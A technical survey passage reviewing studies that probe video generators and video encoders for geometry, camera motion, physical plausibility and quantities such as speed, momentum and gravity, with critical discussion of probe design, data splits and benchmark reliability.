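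Combining several layers or noise levels didn't improve on the best single one. This makes it more likely that Akarken and colleagues' large gains in FLUX came partly from comparing with a poor single noise level.

Larger models were not reliably better. Increasing Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut its point error on a subset of objects by 23 per cent, but increasing CogVideoX from 2 to 5 billion raised its error by 2 per cent. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on scenes, where Wan's error fell from 0.148 to 0.119 and CogVideoX's rose from 0.165 to 0.179. The larger Wan was also trained on additional high-quality video, which may explain its improvement. This remains an open question because no public family of generators varies only the amount of training data.

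### Geometry without objects

Shen and colleagues compared eight video generators with ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The generators were better at geometry. Their pose score averaged 0.527, against 0.330 for the vision-language models, and their depth error averaged 7 per cent, against 11 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the generators, because they processed all 76 frames of each clip and the vision-language models processed only 20.

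The generators did worse when the probe had to group pixels from different views that belong to the same object. The average overlap between the true and predicted objects was 13 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the vision-language models. The generators were also worse at naming the kinds of object in a clip. A generator's features can therefore show quite accurately where a sofa's surfaces are but make it hard to tell that they belong to the same sofa.

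Matching points between views is a poor substitute for a direct test of geometry. When Huang and colleagues matched points to the most similar feature in another view of the same object, DINOv2 was more accurate than any of the generators, although its point maps were the worst. They suspect that video features also encode local motion, which differs between frames even for the same point. If so, El Banani and colleagues' matching test may underrate models that process video.

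### Training on three-dimensional data

Aether is a version of CogVideoX trained further with three-dimensional objectives, mostly on large synthetic scenes from games and simulators. After this training, the point error measured from the model's features fell from 1.748 to 1.566 on real scenes. On objects, the point error rose from 0.485 to 0.501 and the depth error from 0.231 to 0.249.

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, which contained few close views of single objects. Further training adjusts the weights to suit the new examples without protecting features that only other kinds of video need. This explanation is reasonable, but the loss is small, the pose score on objects didn't fall, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

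Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), a separate group, got a gain that did carry over to new data. In *JOG3R*, they connected Open-Sora 1.0 to the decoder of DUSt3R, a network that predicts point maps from pairs of images, and trained the combination on RealEstate10K, a collection of house tours. The table gives the area under the pose accuracy curve up to 30 degrees, a measure similar to AUC@30.

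| Model | House tours (RealEstate10K) | New scenes (DL3DV) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.0, frozen | 38% | 20% |
| Open-Sora 1.0, trained further on video and points | 47% | 34% |
| DUSt3R, as released | 40% | 66% |

The further training also helped on the new scenes, so it does not always harm performance outside the training data. However, house tours and DL3DV both show a camera moving through still surroundings, so they differ less than game worlds and single objects do.

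Huang, Mitra and colleagues describe the results for a frozen Open-Sora 1.0 as "at best, mediocre" and conclude that pretrained video features are not fully consistent in three dimensions. This seems to contradict the results for Wan, but the two generators are very different. Open-Sora 1.0 is an early model whose VAE compresses each frame separately. The researchers also read its features from block 26 of 28, close to the output, where the features of later generators were less useful. CogVideoX, another older model, was also well behind Wan. Strong geometric features are probably a property of the better recent generators rather than of video generation in general.

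### Camera motion with simpler probes

In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) used linear probes, which avoid the problem of attention in the probe. They ran 1,000 house-tour videos through a generator with 11.5 billion parameters and fitted ridge regressions to predict the camera's rotation and position in all 49 frames. They fitted one probe for each combination of 32 blocks and eight noise levels, 256 in total.

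The predictions became more accurate from about block 9 and were best between blocks 13 and 21. Every block had the same kind of probe, a weighted sum, which cannot match points between frames, so the improvement must come from the generator's own computation. This is the clearest evidence that a video generator makes camera pose explicit, but it does not extend to point maps. The lowest reported errors are slightly too low because they are the best of 256 results on the same 100 test videos.

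Bahmani and colleagues also examined when camera motion appears during generation by measuring optical flow in the clean-sample estimates of 200 generated videos. Slow, smooth motion, which comes mainly from the camera, reached about 84 per cent of its final strength in the first tenth of denoising. Quick, detailed motion took until about 40 per cent of the way through denoising to develop. In one example, people's hand movements were still changing halfway through, when the camera's path was already fixed. The camera's path is thus among the first things fixed during generation, as is the layout of a single image.

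Camera motion is also easy to read from the activations of video encoders. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) tested two encoders that are not generators, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, on 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the camera pans left or zooms in. A linear classifier on activations averaged over the whole clip had a mean AUC between 90 and 94 per cent. The encoders must represent the direction of movement itself, because a pan to the left contains much the same frames as a pan to the right in reverse order, and an average of features computed separately for each frame could hardly distinguish the two.

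The best layers were 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the networks. In the middle layers of V-JEPA 2, the features of successive moments in a clip formed a smooth curve, and the camera's position changed steadily along it. Musa and colleagues found that moving along this curve between two moments stayed close to real features, while moving in a straight line did not. A single fixed direction in the activations may therefore describe camera movement poorly, though nobody has yet run this analysis on a generator.

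### From a camera path to a floor plan

Choosing a sensible camera path through a building is harder than recovering the path a camera took through a room. *Evaluating Spatial World Modeling in Video Generators via 3D Camera Trajectory Generation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a model a floor plan and asks for a video of the route on the plan and the matching camera poses. Some routes visit one item and others are longer tours.

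The models learned to recognise free space nearby, but they had trouble going through doorways, choosing the correct room, finding the target and turning to face it. The paper concludes that they lack a reliable representation of how rooms connect. Failure here could also come from misreading the plan or from poor planning, so it is weaker evidence about what the activations contain than a probe result. But the probes for point maps and poses use short clips of places already in view, and success on those does not imply that a model represents the space outside the view.

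## Can video generators tell possible events from impossible ones?

Point maps and camera poses describe static scenes, so they provide little evidence of whether a video generator represents events. To test this, researchers use a method from infant psychology called *violation of expectation*. Infants tend to look longer at something unexpected, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. Psychologists compare how long infants look at that event and at a matched event in which the ball is still there.

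*IntPhys* (Riochet and colleagues, 2018) tests whether machines can tell possible events from impossible ones in computer-rendered clips. It covers object permanence (objects don't vanish), shape constancy (they don't change shape) and spatio-temporal continuity (they don't jump from place to place). Each scene in its development set has two possible and two impossible versions. A video prediction model's raw error depends on many things besides physics, so Riochet and colleagues use it only to choose between possible and impossible events.

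The impossible event sometimes happens in view and sometimes behind a screen. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that an early baseline's error rate on object permanence was 33 per cent when the event was visible and 50 per cent, which is chance, when it was hidden. In the official test set, half of the impossible events are visible, and *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) describes these as relatively easy to detect. A good overall score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model tracks hidden objects.

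InfLevel, from 2022, adds violations of gravity and of solidity, the rule that objects don't pass through each other. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made the scenes more varied and realistic. They report that people are almost always right on the new clips, while most models perform at chance (50 per cent).

Some studies of these benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, and others test whether each video is correctly classified on its own as possible or impossible. Per-video scoring is harder because an ordinary clip of a busy scene may contain more sudden changes than an impossible clip of a quiet one.

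### Prediction error in feature space

The first strong results for video models trained without labels came from V-JEPA, an encoder that predicts the features of missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used the pretrained encoder and predictor without adding a probe or training on the benchmarks. They compared the features V-JEPA predicted with those it computed from the actual frames, and called the difference "surprise". Surprise was higher for impossible events than for possible ones on several benchmarks, including IntPhys. Models that predict pixels scored closer to chance.

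Yann LeCun co-wrote the paper, and the result supports his argument for predicting features rather than pixels. However, the test measures only how a model's prediction error responds to an impossible event. A missing ball changes only a few pixels, so it barely affects a pixel predictor's total error. Such a model could fail the test even if a probe on its activations could tell possible events from impossible ones.

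### Plausibility in the activations of generators

Esmati and colleagues tested whether the activations of three generators, Wan 1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, encode plausibility. They obtained the activations by reverse sampling in 100 steps, averaged them over each clip, and fitted a linear probe for each block to classify single clips as possible or impossible.

Probes on Wan halfway between noise and video were right 81.27 per cent of the time, averaged over its blocks and the categories of IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a version of V-JEPA with about 300 million parameters, averaged 71.36 per cent. All three generators averaged higher than the four encoders compared, which were two sizes of V-JEPA 2 and two of VideoMAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of a video.

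The signal was strongest in the middle and later blocks. Accuracy peaked at block 22 of 30 in Wan (88.9 per cent), block 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and block 17 of 28 in LTX. Accuracy at the best block stayed above 76 per cent at every noise level except the clean end. The result at the noisy end is less impressive than it seems, because a latent recovered by reverse sampling still determines the whole video.

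Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57 with only 20 backward steps. Using 40 steps removed most of that loss, and using a more accurate solver with 20 steps recovered part of it. This sensitivity is a reason to check the results with another method.

Averaging over blocks favours a model whose signal is spread across many blocks over one whose signal is concentrated in a few. Someone choosing a model to probe would care more about its best block. But unlike the 88.9 per cent figure, the average doesn't depend on picking the best block using the test clips.

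Another concern is that Esmati and colleagues put a random 40 per cent of the clips in the test set and don't state that they kept all versions of a scene on the same side of the split. Recognising scenes probably did not inflate the probe's score, because two of the other three versions of an IntPhys scene have the opposite label, so a probe that simply repeated the label of a familiar scene would usually be wrong. Overlap could still help in more complicated ways, which only a split by scene would rule out. The test set is also small, with 144 of the 360 IntPhys development clips.

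On the harder IntPhys 2, every model's accuracy was between about 55 and 68 per cent, and the generators were roughly level with the encoders. LTX was the best generator there, although it had been the weakest on the older benchmarks. Esmati and colleagues had suggested that narrower networks, which use fewer numbers per token, give a clearer plausibility signal, because Wan uses the fewest and LTX the most. LTX's result on IntPhys 2 makes that explanation doubtful.

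### Why another study ranks the encoders higher

Punzo and colleagues also compared V-JEPA, VideoMAE and a generator, but the generator usually came last with their most powerful probe. They used IntPhys 2 and 4,943 matched pairs selected from the Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) benchmark. More than half of these pairs come from InfLevel, so the clips partly overlap with those Esmati and colleagues used. Punzo and colleagues kept all versions of a scene or pair on the same side of the split.

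The table shows the percentage of IntPhys 2 scenes in which both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, and the percentage of MVP pairs in which the probe classified both clips correctly.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear probe | IntPhys 2, attention probe | MVP, linear probe | MVP, attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
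| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video, 13B | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

With the attention probe, V-JEPA is best on MVP and VideoMAE is best on IntPhys 2. With a linear probe on averaged tokens, the kind Esmati and colleagues used, LTX-Video is first on MVP and just behind the leader on IntPhys 2. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. In both, generators do about as well as encoders, or better, when the probe is simple. Encoders do better when the probe can read individual tokens and compare moments in the clip.

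Allowing for the difference in scoring, LTX-Video's linear score on MVP is also not far from the per-video results that Esmati and colleagues report. A probe that classified single clips correctly 71 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get both clips right in only 50 per cent of pairs.

Several other differences may have lowered the generator's scores in Punzo and colleagues' study. They tested only LTX, the weakest of the three generators on IntPhys and InfLevel. They used a distilled version, which its developers had trained further to generate videos in fewer steps. They also gave every model 16 frames, while Esmati and colleagues gave the generators 81 or 97. The VAE compresses 16 frames into only a few latent frames, which may not be enough to follow an object behind a screen. However, Punzo and colleagues searched ten noise levels for LTX, which gave it more chances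 than the encoders to score high.

The results for IntPhys 2 are also imprecise. The test set has only 51 scenes, so each counts for about 2 percentage points, and V-JEPA 2's score with the attention probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. MVP is much more reliable because it has 989 test pairs. V-JEPA's lead over LTX-Video on MVP with the attention probe is too large to dismiss as noise, even though LTX-Video has 13 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the V-JEPA model.

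Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames of the test clips. On MVP, this lowered the attention probe's score by 49 percentage points for LTX-Video and 23 for V-JEPA, so both results depend on the order of events. On IntPhys 2, shuffling did not change the probe's score for V-JEPA 2.1. A model can apparently pass some of these tests using cues unrelated to how an event unfolds.

### Is the signal missing from the latent?

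Esmati and colleagues claim that the diffusion model itself constructs the plausibility signal, citing a linear probe on the clean VAE latent that scored 50 per cent. Ghorbani (2026) tested this claim with Wan's latents for the IntPhys development set in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, a study mainly of models that generate human movement.

A simplified scene shows why a linear probe might fail. Suppose a clip has four frames, and one latent number is 1 when a ball is in a certain place and 0 when it isn't.

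| Version | Value in each frame | Average | Absolute change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: the ball stays | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Possible: there is no ball | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Impossible: the ball vanishes | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Impossible: a ball appears | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |

Averaging over time removes the moment when the ball vanishes and leaves only the share of the clip in which the ball was present. As that share increases, a linear probe's score can only rise or only fall. If it rises, the probe correctly ranks the clip where the ball stays above both impossible clips, but wrongly ranks the empty clip below them. If it falls, the two results swap. Either way, the probe gets two of the four pairings right.

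Time averages also cannot distinguish a ball that rolls smoothly from one that visits the same places in a scrambled order. Ghorbani points out that a linear readout of a time average has this limitation whatever the latent contains.

Keeping the frames separate does not help in the simplified scene. Add up the values of the two possible versions frame by frame, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The two impossible versions add up to the same thing. Any weighted sum $s$ of the frames therefore satisfies

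$$s(\text{stays}) + s(\text{no ball}) = s(\text{vanishes}) + s(\text{appears})$$

If $s$ ranks the clip where the ball stays above the one where it vanishes, it must also rank the clip where a ball appears above the empty one. Apart from ties, every linear probe therefore gets exactly half the pairings right. The effects won't cancel perfectly in real clips, but this probably explains much of what Ghorbani found. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on different forms of the latent, with all four versions of each scene kept on the same side of the split.

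| What the linear classifier receives | Single clips | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Latent averaged over time and space | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Latent averaged over space only | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| Averages in a 4 by 4 grid, for every latent frame | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| The same, plus signed changes between frames | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Absolute changes in the 4 by 4 grid | 61.8% | 77.9% |
| Grid averages plus absolute changes | 62.1% | 79.6% |

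Taking the absolute value, a fixed step with nothing to learn, raised pairwise accuracy from near chance to almost 80 per cent. When Ghorbani shuffled the labels within each scene 1,000 times, no shuffled version did as well. The average change between frames was at most 3 per cent larger in the impossible clips, and a score based on the single largest change was at chance, so the classifier needs information about where and when the changes happen, not just how large they are.

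The latent therefore contains the signal. The prompts in these experiments don't indicate whether a clip is possible, so the diffusion model can only have made information from the latent easier to use.

The evidence still supports a weaker version of Esmati and colleagues' claim. A linear probe can read plausibility from Wan's averaged activations but not from its averaged latent, so something in the diffusion model reorganises the information. It may also do this much better than taking an absolute value does. On single clips, Ghorbani's best readout reached 62 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for Wan's activations, though the 81 per cent figure also includes InfLevel and comes from a different split.

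It is less clear that training was responsible, because Esmati and colleagues did not test a diffusion transformer with random weights. The cancellation in the simplified scene affects only linear readouts, and an untrained transformer is already nonlinear, so it might make some of the signal readable. This missing baseline is more important because Ghorbani showed that a simple fixed nonlinearity is enough to recover a substantial part of the signal.

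A readout that registers abrupt local changes can score well on IntPhys without representing objects that persist behind screens. The probes on Wan might rely on a more refined version of the same cue. Scores are much lower on IntPhys 2, which has moving cameras and more complex occlusions. That would fit this explanation, although those clips are also harder in other ways.

### A test with no probe

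The denoising error gives a way to test a generator without fitting anything to its activations. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, add noise $\epsilon$ to a clip $x$ and measure how well the network predicts that noise:

$$E(x) = \text{average over } t \text{ and } \epsilon \text{ of } \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. A low error roughly means that the clip is probable under the generator's learned distribution. If that distribution follows physical law, the possible clip in a matched pair should have the lower error. Yuan and colleagues report the percentage of pairs in which it doesn't, so lower is better and 50 per cent is chance.

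The test used matched pairs of rendered clips for 12 scenarios, including bouncing balls, pendulums, cloth, flowing water and shadows. Both clips in a pair received the same noise, at ten noise levels, with a prompt that described the ordinary event. The test was also run on the IntPhys development set.

| Generator | Errors on the 12 scenarios | Errors on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6% | 30.5% |
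| Wan 2.1, 14B | 43.8% | 50.8% |
| LTX 0.9.5 | 44.7% | 47.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8% | 43.6% |
| ModelScope | 52.9% | 47.2% |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 43.9% |

Most of these results are close to chance. Hunyuan does clearly better on IntPhys, but so does AnimateDiff relative to most other models, despite being the worst on the 12 scenarios. On the 12 scenarios, newer models, larger models and models given more frames tended to make fewer errors. The ranking on these scenarios agreed moderately with people's ratings of the physics in the generators' own videos (a rank correlation of 0.44), but hardly at all with measures of how attractive the videos look.

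Error rates vary widely between scenarios. Wan 14B made errors on only 13 per cent of pendulum pairs but 64 per cent of pairs with a flowing river. CogVideoX-5B made errors on 81 per cent of pairs with waving cloth. A model insensitive to physics would be near 50 per cent, so the impossible cloth clips were usually easier to denoise for some other reason. Yuan and colleagues suspect a bias towards simplicity. In some impossible clips, part of the cloth freezes, and motionless cloth is easier to predict than fluttering cloth.

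The same problem can push a score to exactly 50 per cent. In the simplified IntPhys scene, suppose that each frame with a ball adds a fixed amount to the denoising error. The clip where the ball stays then has the highest error, the empty clip has the lowest, and both impossible clips fall in between, so half of the comparisons are wrong. The result is the same if the impossible event adds only a little extra error. A generator that scores near chance may therefore still be sensitive to the event, but any effect is smaller than the error added by predicting the ball.

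This helps reconcile the near-chance results with the successful probes. A probe can pick out a small signal because it learns from labelled examples which activations to weigh. The denoising error adds up every discrepancy in the clip, and most of these have nothing to do with physics. The results also resemble Garrido and colleagues' finding for models that predict pixels. V-JEPA's prediction error reveals impossible events without labels, and so far most generators don't match it on that kind of test.

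### Dropping implausible videos early

If a generator's activations contain information about plausibility before a video is finished, a program could abandon implausible videos early and save the remaining computation. Tang and colleagues tried this with a small network that scores plausibility from the activations. For each prompt, the generator starts four videos. The program drops two when the noise level falls to 600 on a scale of 1,000 and another at 400, and the generator finishes the remaining one.

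With CogVideoX-2B, using the scoring network to drop videos before they were finished took 37 per cent less time than finishing all four and then choosing one with the same network. Both methods scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, which has 160 prompts about physical phenomena and uses other AI models to grade the resulting videos. Dropping videos at random scored 0.490.

Tang and colleagues took the unmodified generator's score of 0.370 from the benchmark's own paper, so differences in settings are a likely reason for much of the improvement over it. They attribute that part to starting several videos, which can't be right because a random pick from four videos is no better on average than a single video. The fair estimate of the plausibility signal's contribution is the small gain from 0.490 to 0.515. Early selection raised the score by only 0.002 on CogVideoX-5B. It raised the score from 0.569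 to 0.612 on Wan 14B, but Tang and colleagues found that the scores of kept and dropped videos overlapped heavily on that model.

The scoring network is only moderately accurate. Its AUC on held-out rated videos was 0.66 to 0.68, depending on the generator, compared with 0.49 to 0.63 for Yuan and colleagues' denoising error. Simple linear probes also transferred poorly between generators. Their average AUC was 0.61 on videos from the generator they were fitted to and 0.54, close to chance, on videos from other generators. Much of what the probes learn is therefore probably specific to the errors in one generator's videos. That is still useful for filtering that generator's output, but a general representation of physical plausibility should transfer better.

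## Speed, momentum and gravity in the activations of video generators

A probe that separates possible from impossible clips may detect little more than an abrupt change somewhere in the picture. A probe for speed can't score well that way, because every clip it receives is possible and it has to predict a number for each one instead of choosing between two classes. Probes for continuous quantities can still use other shortcuts. If heavier balls are always larger, a probe can predict mass from size, and then get momentum partly right from mass alone.

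Gravity is harder to guess, because no single frame shows it. Ignoring air resistance, the height of a thrown ball is

$$z(t) = z_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $z_0$ is its starting height, $v_0$ its upward launch speed and $g$ the strength of gravity. One frame gives one height, and many combinations of the three unknowns would produce it. Two frames give the average speed between them. Three frames, each a time $\Delta$ apart, give gravity:

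$$g = -\frac{z(t+\Delta) - 2z(t) + z(t-\Delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Speed is the first derivative of position and gravitational acceleration is the second, so a network has to combine positions from at least three moments to measure gravity. For example, a ball at heights of 1.00, 1.10 and 1.15 metres at half-second intervals rises by 10 centimetres and then by 5, which implies a gravitational acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared.

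### Three simulated scenarios

Kneifl and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, using 200 simulated 3.4-second videos for each of three scenarios. In the rolling scenario, a ball crosses a wooden floor under an overhead camera, at 3 to 12 centimetres per second in any direction. In the collision scenario, two balls collide without losing energy, and the probes predict their total momentum and the angle between their paths before contact. In the projectile scenario, a ball flies through the air, and the probes predict gravity and the launch angle.

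Gravity in the projectile clips varies between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared, about a fiftieth of its strength on Earth, so that the ball stays in the air for the whole clip. A probe therefore has to measure how sharply the path bends. The test shows whether acceleration can be read from the activations, but not whether the generator has learned how fast things normally fall.

Kneifl and colleagues added noise to the videos at six levels and fitted ridge probes to the activations on the balls. They also fitted ridge probes to the network's input, which is the noisy latent and the clean first frame. The table gives the R² of the activation probes when the latent is halfway between noise and video, averaged over ten blocks. The R² of the input probes is in brackets.

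| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Rolling direction, x | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Rolling direction, y | 0.99 (0.79) | 0.98 (0.56) | 0.90 (0.90) |
| Total momentum | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Angle before collision | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
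| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |

Rolling speed is nearly as easy to read from the input as from the activations, but gravity and launch angle are much harder to read from the input. Even at the cleanest level tested, the activations of all three models scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher than the input on these two. As with plausibility, the network can't have added this information, but it put the information in a form that can be read with a weighted sum.

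The lead over the input also depends on the averaging. For the ball's radius in the rolling clips, Wan's activations beat the input by 0.68 when both were averaged over the disk on the ball, but only by 0.04 when both were averaged over the whole frame. The disk grows with the ball, so averaging the latent over it removes most of the evidence of size. Averaging over the disk does not put the input at the same disadvantage for gravity, where the input scored even lower over the whole frame. Kneifl and colleagues did not probe an untrained transformer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement random attention layers would have produced.

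When the latent was almost pure noise, the input probes were at chance for every quantity, but the rolling ball's speed and direction were already readable from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX. Scores for both models peaked while the latent was still very noisy. In Open-Sora, scores rose only near the midpoint. The quantities were readable from the first few blocks to the last, and scores were highest in the early to middle blocks.

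The result for direction near pure noise is less secure than the halfway results. The disk follows the ball, so the disk's movement can reveal the direction. The researchers checked for this with the mirrored-disk test, but only at the halfway level.

### Gravity from a single frame

The probes above read an average over the whole clip. Kneifl and colleagues also probed one moment at a time, to find out whether the network brings information from other frames to the tokens of a single frame. Neither speed nor gravity was readable from one frame of the original video. The clean latent for one moment did better on speed, because the VAE merges four video frames into each latent frame, but its R² for gravity was only 0.07 to 0.12. This is unsurprising, since four frames last a sixth of a second, and a gravity of 0.2 bends the ball's path by less than 3 millimetres in that time.

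The activations for the same moment reached 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the model. The attention layers must therefore have gathered information from other frames and placed it in the tokens on the ball. Kneifl and colleagues describe the result as "computed globally but stored locally".

The ball's position could explain part of this score, because stronger gravity leaves the ball lower late in the clip. If the simulator drew gravity, launch speed and starting height independently from the published ranges, the ball's exact height halfway through the clip would explain about a fifth of the variation in gravity, and its height in the last frame would explain about half. The activations may encode that height, though an average over a disk of pixels does not. Height could therefore account for much of the score at the lower end of its range, but it is much less likely to explain 0.81 or the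 scores of about 0.9 from the whole clip.

### Where the information sits

In the rolling and projectile scenarios, the disk on the ball covers only 1 to 2 per cent of the tokens, yet it gave better predictions than the average of the whole frame. Its scores were also 0.04 to 0.09 higher on average than those from the single token at the ball's centre. Scores stayed level as the disk grew from the ball's radius to one and a half times that, and fell as it grew further. The information thus covers the ball and perhaps a narrow margin around it.

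A disk of the same size fixed away from the ball did far worse, especially in CogVideoX. So the whole-frame average fails partly because the background tokens contain little that a linear probe can use, not only because it mixes in too many of them.

Total momentum is an exception, because the whole-frame average predicted it better than the average over the two balls in all three models, with an R² of 0.90 against 0.76 in CogVideoX. Momentum depends on mass, which in these videos depends on the ball's size, and averaging over a disk scaled to each ball partly hides that size. The result for momentum is therefore weaker evidence about dynamics than the result for gravity.

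### Before and after a collision

A ball in the collision scenario has one constant speed before contact and another afterwards. Kneifl and colleagues used this to test whether the tokens for a given moment encode the ball's speed at that moment. For each speed, they fitted separate probes to the activations from before and after the collision. For the speed before the collision, the table gives the score from the later activations as a share of the score from the earlier ones. For the speed after the collision, it gives the reverse.

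| Speed to predict | Activations used | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the collision | From before it | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| Before the collision | From after it | 67% | 51% | 10% |

The right side always gave the better prediction, so the tokens carry more information about the ball's current state. But they also carry a good deal of information about its speed on the other side of the collision. The two speeds have a correlation of only 0.22, far too low for a probe to get these results by inferring one from the other.

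Kneifl and colleagues call the first row "anticipation", but the model doesn't need to forecast the outcome. It receives the whole noisy clip at once, and its attention layers can copy information backwards from frames in which the collision has already happened. A test of forecasting would have to withhold those frames.

### New scenes and what recalibration concedes

A probe that has only learned what speed looks like on one wooden floor should fail in other scenes. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues took the probes fitted to the rolling and collision scenarios and applied them to scenes with a single change. They replaced the floor with a chequerboard, the ball with a soda can, the overhead camera with an oblique one, or the two colliding balls with five.

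Without adjustment, the probes often failed badly, with a negative R² in 26 of 57 tests and a median R² of 0.16. Yet the predictions still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90. Suppose, for example, that three balls roll at 6, 8 and 10 centimetres per second, and the probe predicts 12, 16 and 20. The correlation is perfect, but R² is −24 because the errors are much larger than the differences between the balls' speeds.

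Kneifl and colleagues therefore recalibrated each probe with two numbers, a gain $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$\hat q = a\,(w \cdot h) + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ on ten videos from the new scene and kept the probe's weights $w$ fixed. The table gives the median R² over all the quantities tested, before and after this fit.

| Change | Wan 2.1, before | Wan 2.1, after | CogVideoX-1.5, before | CogVideoX-1.5, after | Open-Sora 2.0, before | Open-Sora 2.0, after |
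|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.89 | −30.70 | 0.03 |
| Ball to can | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −14.13 | 0.65 |
| Camera angle | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.38 | 0.45 | −29.19 | 0.05 |
| Two balls to five | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | −0.57 | 0.32 |

Across all the changes, the recalibrated medians were 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.981 and 0.977 in the original scenes. Open-Sora fell from 0.842 to 0.295. New probes fitted to Open-Sora's activations on the chequerboard reached a median of 0.93, so the activations still contain the information, but in a different form from the one on the wooden floor. A high score in one scene therefore seems to be weak evidence that a model represents a quantity in the same way in other scenes.

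In an unfamiliar scene, the probe cannot give a speed in metres per second until it has been recalibrated on ten labelled videos. Without recalibration, only the ordering of slow and fast carries over, and that may be the ordering of speeds in the image. If the camera position stays the same, a ball that rolls twice as fast also crosses twice as many pixels per frame, so changing the floor, or the shape or number of objects, cannot separate speed in the scene from speed in the image. The oblique camera can, because a distant ball then crosses fewer pixels than a near one moving at the same speed. With that camera, the recalibrated R² for speed was only 0.54 in Wan and 0.47 in CogVideoX. The results for direction in Wan were much better, at 0.91 and 0.84 for its two components.

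The transfer tests also left out the projectile scenario. The gravity results are the strongest evidence that these networks compute something that isn't plainly visible in their input, but nobody has checked whether the gravity probes work in a second scene.

Probes on the whole-frame average transferred only to the can, where the floor and the number of objects stayed the same. Their median score was 0.77 for that change and close to zero for the other three, as expected if most of the average describes the background.

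### Encoders and simpler animations

Motion can also be decoded from video encoders that don't generate video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 on simulated videos of a ball moving in a straight line, with constant velocity in 392 videos and constant acceleration in 280. Speed and the magnitude of acceleration were decodable from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably decodable only about a third of the way through the network, at roughly the depth where linear probes begin to separate physically possible clips from impossible ones.

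Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders do not first compute velocity and then derive acceleration from it. Their videos are a weak test of this because every accelerating ball starts from rest. A ball with twice the acceleration therefore moves twice as fast at every moment and covers twice the distance, so a probe can rank the accelerations from speed or distance alone. Kneifl and colleagues varied launch speed separately from gravity, which makes their task much harder to solve this way.

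The two studies also found the information in different places. After the transition in V-JEPA 2, a linear probe could decode the ball's direction from individual patches across the frame, and a probe fitted to one half of the frame worked on the other half. In the generators, tokens away from the ball contained little of this information. The training task may explain the difference, since a generator has to produce the right pixels at each position, but the studies also used different videos and probes. Joseph and colleagues warn that diffusion models may be organised differently.

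They also compared the directions in activation space that their probes use. Those for the ball's direction of motion overlapped with those for plausibility no more than random directions would. At least in this encoder, motion and plausibility seem to be represented separately, so decoding one successfully is little evidence that the other can be decoded. Good results with a single ball also may not carry over to busier scenes. On CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, the R² for an object's velocity, averaged by shape, reached only about 0.2.

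Esmati and colleagues ran a smaller regression test on generators, using two-dimensional animations of a ball following a parabola. They used reverse sampling and trained linear probes on the average of all tokens. For launch position, R² was at least 0.99 in all three generators. For launch velocity, it was 0.88 in Wan 1.3B and at least 0.99 in CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did equally well.

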